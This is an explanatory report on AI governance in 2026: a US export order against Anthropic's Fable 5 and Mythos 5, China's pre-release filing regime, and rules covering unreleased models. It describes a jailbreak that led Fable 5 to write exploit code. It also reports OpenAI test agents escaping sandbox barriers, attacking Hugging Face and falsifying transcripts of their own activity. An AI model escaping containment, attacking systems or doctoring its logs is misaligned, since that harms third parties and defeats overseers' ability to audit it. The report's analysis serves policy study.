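Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

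The government had helped test Fable 5 before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). If so, the approval was informal and protected the company for three days.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a Commerce Department licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported from a copy seen by Bloomberg. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

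American citizens could lawfully have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

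### The dispute over the jailbreak

Lutnick wrote that the models might end up with military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern, but he gave Anthropic no specific evidence of this. The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. When they used it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

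*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's side as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and called the export order a reluctant last resort.

Anthropic responded on the evening of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases across the industry. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones,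 including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

Anthropic ran these tests itself while it was losing customers, but other researchers could repeat them because the models it named were available to the public. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

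Both accounts may be largely true, because Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a buffer around the dangerous ones. According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers got the model to answer requests within this buffer, which gave them help with routine defensive work but not access to the capabilities that set the model apart. Officials could therefore correctly say that someone had defeated a safeguard, and Anthropic could reply that the model had produced nothing dangerous.

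There was no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is, so neither side could use one to settle the matter. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low for taking users beyond existing tools, but it might score higher for how little effort it needs, since the prompts were apparently so simple.

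The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. A person close to the company told Reuters that the administration contacted it on the Friday. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had only hours to study the report and train a new safeguard before the letter arrived.

### How the order ended

Talks began at once and continued almost daily. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick asking what standards he had applied, whether other models had the same capability, what would persuade him to rescind the order and who would decide. They requested answers by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

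That day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he had determined that safeguards were now good enough for certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The organisations on a list attached to the letter, and their foreign employees, no longer needed a licence. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change and that Lutnick reserved the right to alter the list "at any time".

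The second letter was a true waiver, because everyone not on the list still needed a licence. The public learned of it from journalists who had seen a copy.

Meanwhile Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but interrupts ordinary programming work more often. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the new safeguards and the ones in place when Lutnick issued his order, and found both extraordinarily strong.

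Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. In return, as Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic published its own, longer list:

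- **Early access.** Government partners can test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release, if the model materially advances capabilities relevant to national security.
- **Information.** Anthropic will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- **Resources.** It will assign staff and computing power to joint research with the government.
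- **A common standard.** It will help to develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

None of these commitments lets the government block a release. But Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to take officials' objections to its next model seriously, although no statute requires the company to submit it for testing.

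### The law behind the letter

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company can normally check the regulations to see whether it needs a licence. BIS can also send a company an is-informed letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a named item. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment.

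According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had already used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. A letter covering access to an AI model by every foreign national in the world was new.

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 CFR 744.22, concerns military intelligence. Under paragraph (b) of BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, the bureau may tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" of any item under the regulations. There must be an unacceptable risk that the item will serve military intelligence in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or certain other listed countries. BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic could not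 have expected to get a licence simply by applying.

This provision fits a sale to a front company for Russian military intelligence, but it fits much less well when the user is a Canadian programmer or a British government laboratory. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on that basis unprecedented.

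The second provision, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), covers emerging technologies essential to national security. It allows interim controls, such as "informing a person that a license is required for export". An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. But Congress limited it to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and that identification process must include a public comment period. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the required process before naming the models and, if not, what authority it had to skip that process.

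### Is answering a prompt an export?

Even if the provisions cover a model like Fable 5, they apply only to exports. Sending an item out of the country is an export. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, so is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export because the law treats it as a shipment to that person's home country. For example, an American chip company that shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer in its Texas office has exported the design to India. The rule exempts permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees.

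The answer then depends on the meaning of "release". CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15* reproduces the regulation, which lists two ways to release technology: letting a foreign person inspect something that reveals it, or exchanging it in speech or writing. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with Fable 5's weights probably receives technology in this sense. A customer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, without seeing the weights, design or source code.

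For this reason, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat the exchange as a release of the model. The essay cites BIS's 2016 explanation that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

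Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June. It would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had the power Lutnick claimed.

The published control list had no entry for Fable 5 either. The Biden administration had written a rule to add certain model weights to the list, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical criteria for the AI models that concern it, using a category meant for items it has not yet classified. Developers would then know in advance which models need a licence.

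### The case for the government

The government could first point to the breadth of section 744.22(b). It covers "any item subject to" the regulations, on the control list or not, and lets BIS decide which risks are unacceptable. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, considers the overall legal framework at least plausible on its face.

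He also offers an argument that avoids the problem of release, because the government would not have to show that a user had obtained the model. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, which include some software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 writes working attack code for a user in Moscow, the answer may be controlled technology even though the model's weights never leave the server.

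Another argument is that large-scale access to a model amounts to a slow transfer of the technology, because someone can train a new model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models' capabilities through this process, called distillation. But the comparison with ordinary software counts against the argument. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

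The practical case is stronger than the legal one. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, and only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. Within three days of the launch, a company that Anthropic trusted had reported a way past them. *The once and future fable 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if people can put forbidden cybersecurity questions to Fable 5, the safeguards have failed and there is reason to worry. Officials could not have known on 12 June what other people could do with the method, and waiting might have let someone use it in an attack. They also had no statute designed for the purpose. Just Security observes that a government without broader AI safety rules may have only private, one-off orders to use.

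These arguments justify a short emergency pause better than they justify the order Lutnick wrote. A jailbreak is equally useful to American and foreign criminals, but the order restricted only foreigners. The argument from outputs would support a ban on particular kinds of answer, but Lutnick restricted whole models without identifying any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. The government's best legal claim was probably over direct access to the weights, and restricting that access would have affected some of Anthropic's staff and none of its ordinary customers.

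### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, depended on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. On 23 June it filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal court in Washington. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked a judge to set the directive aside. It also said it would seek a preliminary order to stop the government from enforcing the directive during the case.

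Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the president's economic sanctions powers.

The court never ruled on these questions because Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). The government can therefore rely on the same legal theory again, and the next company to receive such a letter will have no ruling from this case to cite.

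### OpenAI's staged release

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to a short list of partners that the government had approved. OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do, and the officials had asked the company to begin with a small group. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability in the following weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

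There is no public sign that the Commerce Department sent OpenAI an is-informed letter or that OpenAI needed a licence. OpenAI launched its model while Fable 5 was still off the market, but it may also have had its own reasons to be cautious with a model that was strong at cybersecurity. Still, it based the first stage of a major launch on a request from officials and complained about it in public, which suggests it would have preferred to launch differently.

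### What the order can and cannot tell us

Under the five-part test, Anthropic faced something very close to a binding approval requirement for 18 days. It could not lawfully give a foreign national access to Fable 5 without a licence, and it risked criminal penalties for doing so. But Lutnick created the requirement after the release, for two models from one company, and there was nothing to waive until he signed the letter. He could then grant exceptions or end the requirement with another letter, without having to find that an emergency existed or had passed.

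Anthropic had no way to look up beforehand which safeguard weakness would stop it from releasing a model without a licence, and it is still unclear exactly how it satisfied the government. Axios called the arrangement an "ad hoc regulatory regime". In its 12 June statement, Anthropic asked that any power to block releases rest on a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Such a law would bind officials as well as developers, because officials would have to apply a known test before blocking or allowing a release.

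This case is a poor guide to how the government would act in another crisis. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. A company on better terms with the administration might have received a phone call and a week to fix the problem. Outsiders can't tell how much the jailbreak and the dispute each influenced Lutnick's decision.

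The crisis also pushed officials towards restriction, because they feared what foreign users might do with the model. In a war or a large cyberattack, officials might instead want a powerful model in use as quickly as possible, and the Fable 5 case does not show how much risk they would accept to achieve that. Organisations that defend critical infrastructure were among the first to regain Mythos 5, so officials were at least willing to restore a model early where they saw a security benefit. But they did so after two weeks of talks, with no attack under way.

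The order was unusually effective because Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers, could not separate foreign users from Americans, and obeyed within hours. A developer that checked its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans, and one that had published its weights would have had no way to recall the copies. A company that challenged the order in court might have won.

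## Does China require approval before release?

China comes closer to a binding approval requirement than the United States or the European Union. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot or an image generator to the Chinese public has generally had to assess its safety and file it with the government. Officials act against companies that launch without doing so. But the published tests deal mainly with unlawful or offensive content, especially political content, and don't measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could escape human control. The rules apply only to public services inside mainland China, so a developer can apparently publish a model's weights without filing anything.

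### Filing and registration

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the rules in July 2023 with six other central government bodies, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). Article 17, the most important provision, requires some providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. It applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The measures do not define this phrase, but the number of filings suggests that officials read it broadly.

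A company files its service if it offers its own model to the public or runs someone else's unfiled open model on its own servers. A company whose app calls an already filed model through an API goes through a lighter procedure called registration. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？* explains that a filing has to cover the model's origin, training data, abilities and safeguards, while a registration mainly identifies who runs the app and which model it uses. For example, a language school that adds an AI tutor built on a filed model registers the tutor and doesn't have to account for the model's training.

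Local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) handle registrations themselves and receive filings, which the national office completes. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Those totals were up from 748 and 435 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that these counts of services don't equal the number of models or companies.

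### Is a filing an approval?

The word "filing" suggests that a company only has to notify the government, and the text of the measures partly supports this reading. Article 17 doesn't expressly forbid a company to launch before its filing is complete. Article 23 deals separately with services that need an administrative permit under other laws, which implies that a filing is not formally a permit.

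In practice, a filing works much more like an approval than a notification. Mondaq describes it as a step before launch, and once a service is live, its operator must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. Beijing officials announced at a February 2026 press conference that they had cut the average filing time to two months by guiding companies one to one, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). A simple notification would be unlikely to need that much time or guidance.

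Officials also enforce the requirement. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against abuses of AI and made unfiled and unregistered services one of its first targets. In the first phase it dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other products, although that total includes other violations. Mondaq describes a company that added a question-and-answer function to its product through a filed model's API and assumed that the model's filing was enough. Local inspectors disagreed and made the company correct the omission.

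That company's product had reached the public before anyone checked it, as many of the 14,000 presumably had. Enforcement is weak, but the law still requires companies to meet the requirement before release. American drug law also required review before sale in 1960, and thalidomide still reached thousands of patients.

It is harder to judge how demanding the review is, because much of the CAC's practice is not public. Its latest notice gives the number of completed filings but not the number of refusals. The measures don't specify which tests officials run themselves, why they may reject a company or how long the review may take. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on the national standard that companies use to prepare for the review.

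### What the national standard tests

The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes its test methods. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but its drafters wrote it to support filing and registration. CSET's editors question how far officials can enforce its stricter parts in an industry with fierce competition and rapid updates.

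To test a model's answers, a company builds three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month. It then draws random samples from each.

| Questions in the bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that may draw out unsafe content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers are free of all the listed risks |
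| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

The third bank stops a company from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. It must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, and a model fails if it refuses to answer too many of them.

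The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information;
- nine kinds of discrimination, such as by ethnicity, sex, age or occupation;
- five commercial violations, including infringement of intellectual property and disclosure of trade secrets;
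- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy;
- two failures of accuracy or reliability, which matter for services such as medical or financial information.

The bank of 2,000 questions must contain at least 50 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups (850 in all) and at least 20 on each of the other 14 risks (280 in all). The company may choose the subjects of the remaining 870. The bank of questions that the model should refuse has to cover only the first two groups.

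The pass marks apply to each sample as a whole, so a model can pass despite a serious weakness in one area. For example, a company might include only the minimum number of questions about terrorism, and its model might give a harmful answer to every one. Those questions would make up 2.5% of the first bank (50 questions) and 4% of the bank of questions that the model should refuse (20 questions). If the model did well on everything else, it would probably pass both tests.

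### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

None of the 31 risks is about helping someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Some of the political categories may overlap with the first two. An assessor could count instructions for a bomb as promoting terrorism or endangering national security, and another category covers any other content that Chinese law prohibits. A company could therefore add questions about weapons to its banks, but the standard doesn't require it to.

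The method would be a poor way to find dangerous capabilities. The assessor checks whether an answer contains forbidden content, so a model that knows how to make a pathogen passes as long as it refuses to explain. CAISI avoids this problem by testing some models with their safeguards reduced or removed. The Chinese tests also consist of questions and answers, and a model that refuses in that setting may behave differently when it works for hours as an agent with access to other computers.

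The standard's few security rules require developers to look for hidden backdoors in a model, audit its code and guard against malicious inputs. These rules protect the service from attackers but do little to protect other people from the model. The CAC may test for more than the published standard covers when it reviews a filing, but it has not said so publicly.

### What the filing rules leave out

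The measures don't apply to a company or research institute that develops and uses generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. For example, a company can give its staff a chatbot without filing it, according to Mondaq. The measures also don't apply to services offered only to users abroad. If a service provided from abroad into China breaks the rules, Article 20 requires the CAC to ask other bodies to take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking the service.

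The gap for open weights may matter more, because many leading Chinese developers publish their models. The measures define a generative AI service as using the technology to provide content to the public, and they don't mention the publication of weights. On that wording, a developer in Hangzhou could put a new model on an international download site without filing it. The developer, or any other company hosting the model, would have to file before offering it to the mainland public as a chatbot, but people elsewhere could already be running it by then.

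The rules are also unclear about updates. The standard calls for a company to repeat its own safety assessment after an important update, and Article 17 requires providers to amend their filings when necessary. But Mondaq notes that the public rules don't specify exactly how much additional training turns a filed model into one that needs its own filing. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to only one existing filing. That is few for such a fast-moving industry, although companies may file new versions as new services.

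### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the government added duties for providers but did not change the basic design of the filing system. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, providers have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and an October amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI that covers ethics and risk monitoring. Under a guide published in September, providers are to immediately report serious incidents such as large data leaks or grave violations of socialist core values.

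In August 2025, ministries also proposed an ethics review for some AI research. Under that draft, developers of highly autonomous decision-making systems would have to pass an initial review and then apply for a second one by experts. Such a review could take place before a developer had a product to file.

In 2026 Chinese officials paid more attention to loss of control. A May policy on AI agents named "operational loss of control" as a security risk and called on developers to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. On 1 September a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, warned of frontier models that bypass their test environments and attack real systems. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported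 in July that the authorities had started building a benchmark for evaluating models, with data leaks and hallucinations among the concerns.

If the agent standard makes passing a loss-of-control test a condition of filing, China would have a pre-release requirement covering one of the dangers that matter most in takeover scenarios. Some experts support moving in that direction. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance. The report has no legal force and doesn't represent the government's position.

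Export controls may become a second barrier to release. On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that they would cover the weights and source code of models trained on "important data" with at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten best on certain measures. Running such a model on servers abroad would count as an export, so the draft would cover some services for foreign users that the 2023 measures do not.

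Companies already have to register these exports in advance while the list is in draft, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls unprecedented. The proposed licences would require companies to get approval for transfers abroad. But open-source technology would be exempt, and the government plans automatic licences for some other exports. The ministry says the controls are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. But models would need a licence based on their size and ranking, regardless of whether anyone had found them dangerous.

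### The five-part test

For a public service in mainland China, the 2023 measures meet most of the test. The provider carries out the security assessment, but the national CAC has to complete the filing, so someone other than the developer must act. Officials treat launching without a filing as a violation, even though Article 17 doesn't explicitly ban it. The measures are stricter than the American drug law of 1938 in that they set no deadline for the CAC and don't count silence as consent, so a company has to wait if the review is slow.

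Under Article 21, officials punish violations using the penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. If those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct it or the case is serious. For a large company, losing access to the Chinese market would be far worse than a warning.

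The measures contain no waiver, whereas the EU allows an emergency derogation from its conformity assessment. Chinese officials would hardly need one, though. The measures set no minimum review period, so the CAC could complete a filing in a day without making an exception to any published rule. It could also decline to enforce the filing requirement against an unfiled service, or the agencies that issued the measures could amend them for everyone.

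Suppose a cyberattack shut down Chinese hospitals and the government wanted a powerful new model in use at once. Hospital technicians could use it internally without a filing, because they would not be offering a service to the public. If the government wanted everyone to have access, the CAC could rush the filing. The public might then get a model that nobody had properly checked for political content or discrimination. But even without the rush, the published standard would not require anyone to test the model's ability to attack computers or evade control.

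## What rules apply to a model that is never released?

Developers in the United States, the EU and China need no government approval to test a frontier model or use it internally. Rules on release therefore cannot prevent harm that a model does during development. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and the model mainly responsible was never meant for public release.

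A model can also do harm when an army or a government agency adopts it. The US government requires approval for particular weapons and particular uses of AI, and officials can waive these requirements. But a developer can release a model without meeting any of them.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the agents with reduced safeguards in a closed environment without internet access.

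LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents bypassed the barriers that separated them from the internet and from each other. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face and compromised part of its infrastructure. Some of the agents falsified the transcripts of their own activity, which investigators would normally use to find out what had happened.

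The agents ran on at least two models. OpenAI described the one behind most of the damage as an internal model "not intended for public release". Another was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. A government review before release could have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI would have had no reason to submit the internal model.

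In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In June, OpenAI agents broke into an Australian government health portal. Google has disclosed that its Gemini model hacked three companies during tests in May.

### What California learns about internal use

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The safety framework that a developer has to publish must also cover internal use, the Future of Privacy Forum notes.

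The duty applies to every such assessment carried out, including those by outside evaluators. But SB 53 sets no standard for how thorough an assessment must be, and the state receives a summary without the underlying data. LawAI points out that a developer can therefore limit what officials learn by looking less closely at its own risks. It recommends replacing the summaries with quarterly risk reports on set topics, including the automation of AI research. It also recommends requiring an update within 24 hours if a risk rises well above the level last reported.

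OpenAI probably had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach as a critical safety incident, because SB 53 defines that term narrowly. The reporting duty also applies only to models above the law's computing threshold, and public information doesn't show whether the internal model was above it. Even if OpenAI had been required to report the breach, it would only have had to give the date, the reason the incident qualified, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use.

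### Does EU incident reporting cover unreleased models?

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market. It also excludes models solely for scientific research, and AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act's preamble adds that a developer's duties don't apply to a model it uses for purely internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

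Read literally, these provisions would let a company use its most capable model in-house for years to write code and design the next model, without any obligations to the Commission. If an army buys a model that is also on general sale in the EU, the military exclusion exempts the army's own system, but the developer still has its duties for the model.

Some legal writers think the Act requires a developer that plans to sell a model in the EU to comply from the start of development, though enforcement has to wait until the launch. This reading would cover GPT-5.6 Sol before 9 July. It is much harder to apply to a model that the developer never intends to sell.

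The dispute matters most for incident reports. Developers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the Commission's AI Office, but the Act's definition of the term was written for AI systems, before legislators added the rules on models. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
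- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Hugging Face breach could plausibly count only as harm to property, and LawAI notes that lawyers tend to read "property" here to mean physical objects. On that reading, OpenAI would have had nothing to report.

The Commission takes a broader view in its guidelines, which count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, has similar wording, but neither document binds the courts. One of the Commission's examples is "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI infers from this that such breaches include attacks by a model as well as attacks on one.

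LawAI then argues that GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the breach brought the whole incident under the Act. In its view, once a report was due, it had to cover every model that played a significant role, because a report that left out the model most responsible would hardly contain the "relevant information" the Act requires. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the involvement of a model intended for the market. The case for a legal duty to report would have been much weaker if the internal model had acted alone.

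OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. It did not report the RubyGems incident, and it hasn't said whether it reported the Australian one. LawAI suggests that companies may tend to read the reporting duty narrowly. But OpenAI may have judged the RubyGems incident less serious, so the missing report is limited evidence of how it reads the law. The EU's courts have not yet settled how broadly the duty applies.

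LawAI proposes that the EU require reports on purely internal models that have a foreseeable and substantial effect inside the EU. It also suggests protecting reporting companies from sanctions, as aviation regulators do. Either change would give officials more information, but a developer could still run the model without their approval.

### The pauses OpenAI chose

OpenAI twice stopped some of its own training after these incidents. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the deployment of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

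The second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, according to the Press Trust of India, said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with access to tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

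No authority is publicly known to have ordered either pause, and OpenAI kept control over when to restart. For a model in training, a developer's willingness to stop may matter more than anything it does at release, because the agents in the Hugging Face case caused damage during a test.

Ordinary criminal law still applies inside a company. LawAI sees a "colorable argument" that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, covers break-ins by a developer's AI agents. A court would first have to decide whose intent counts when nobody at the company meant the agents to attack. LawAI wants Congress to extend the law to developers who recklessly cause such break-ins. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may also lead to penalties, but a court can impose them only after the fact.

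One proposal on LawAI's site would require "comprehension audits" during development. The people responsible for a piece of AI research would have to explain it to independent auditors. If they couldn't show that they understood it, work on it would stop until they could. The proposal responds to the growing share of code that AI systems write at the leading developers. Its authors know of no published scheme that makes passing such a test a condition of continuing the work.

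### The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department has had a gate for some autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). As Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains, a covered weapon needs approval from senior officials at two points, in addition to the normal weapons review:

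- **Before formal development:** the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering.
- **Before fielding:** the vice chairman, the under secretary for policy and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive this senior review in a case of "urgent military need". This rule looks the most like the waiver in a takeover scenario of all the American rules on AI, since one official can set aside a safety review of a dangerous system because time is short, without waiting for the president or Congress to declare an emergency.

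A law summarised by AGORA requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The committees may therefore learn of a waiver after the weapon is in use, and the notice gives them no veto.

It is hard to tell how much difference the review makes. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or officials had waived the review for those that did. The department has since disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

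The directive was in force in 2026, but on 5 June President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. According to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump also told the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command.

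A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how he would limit the risks if a new version shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force.

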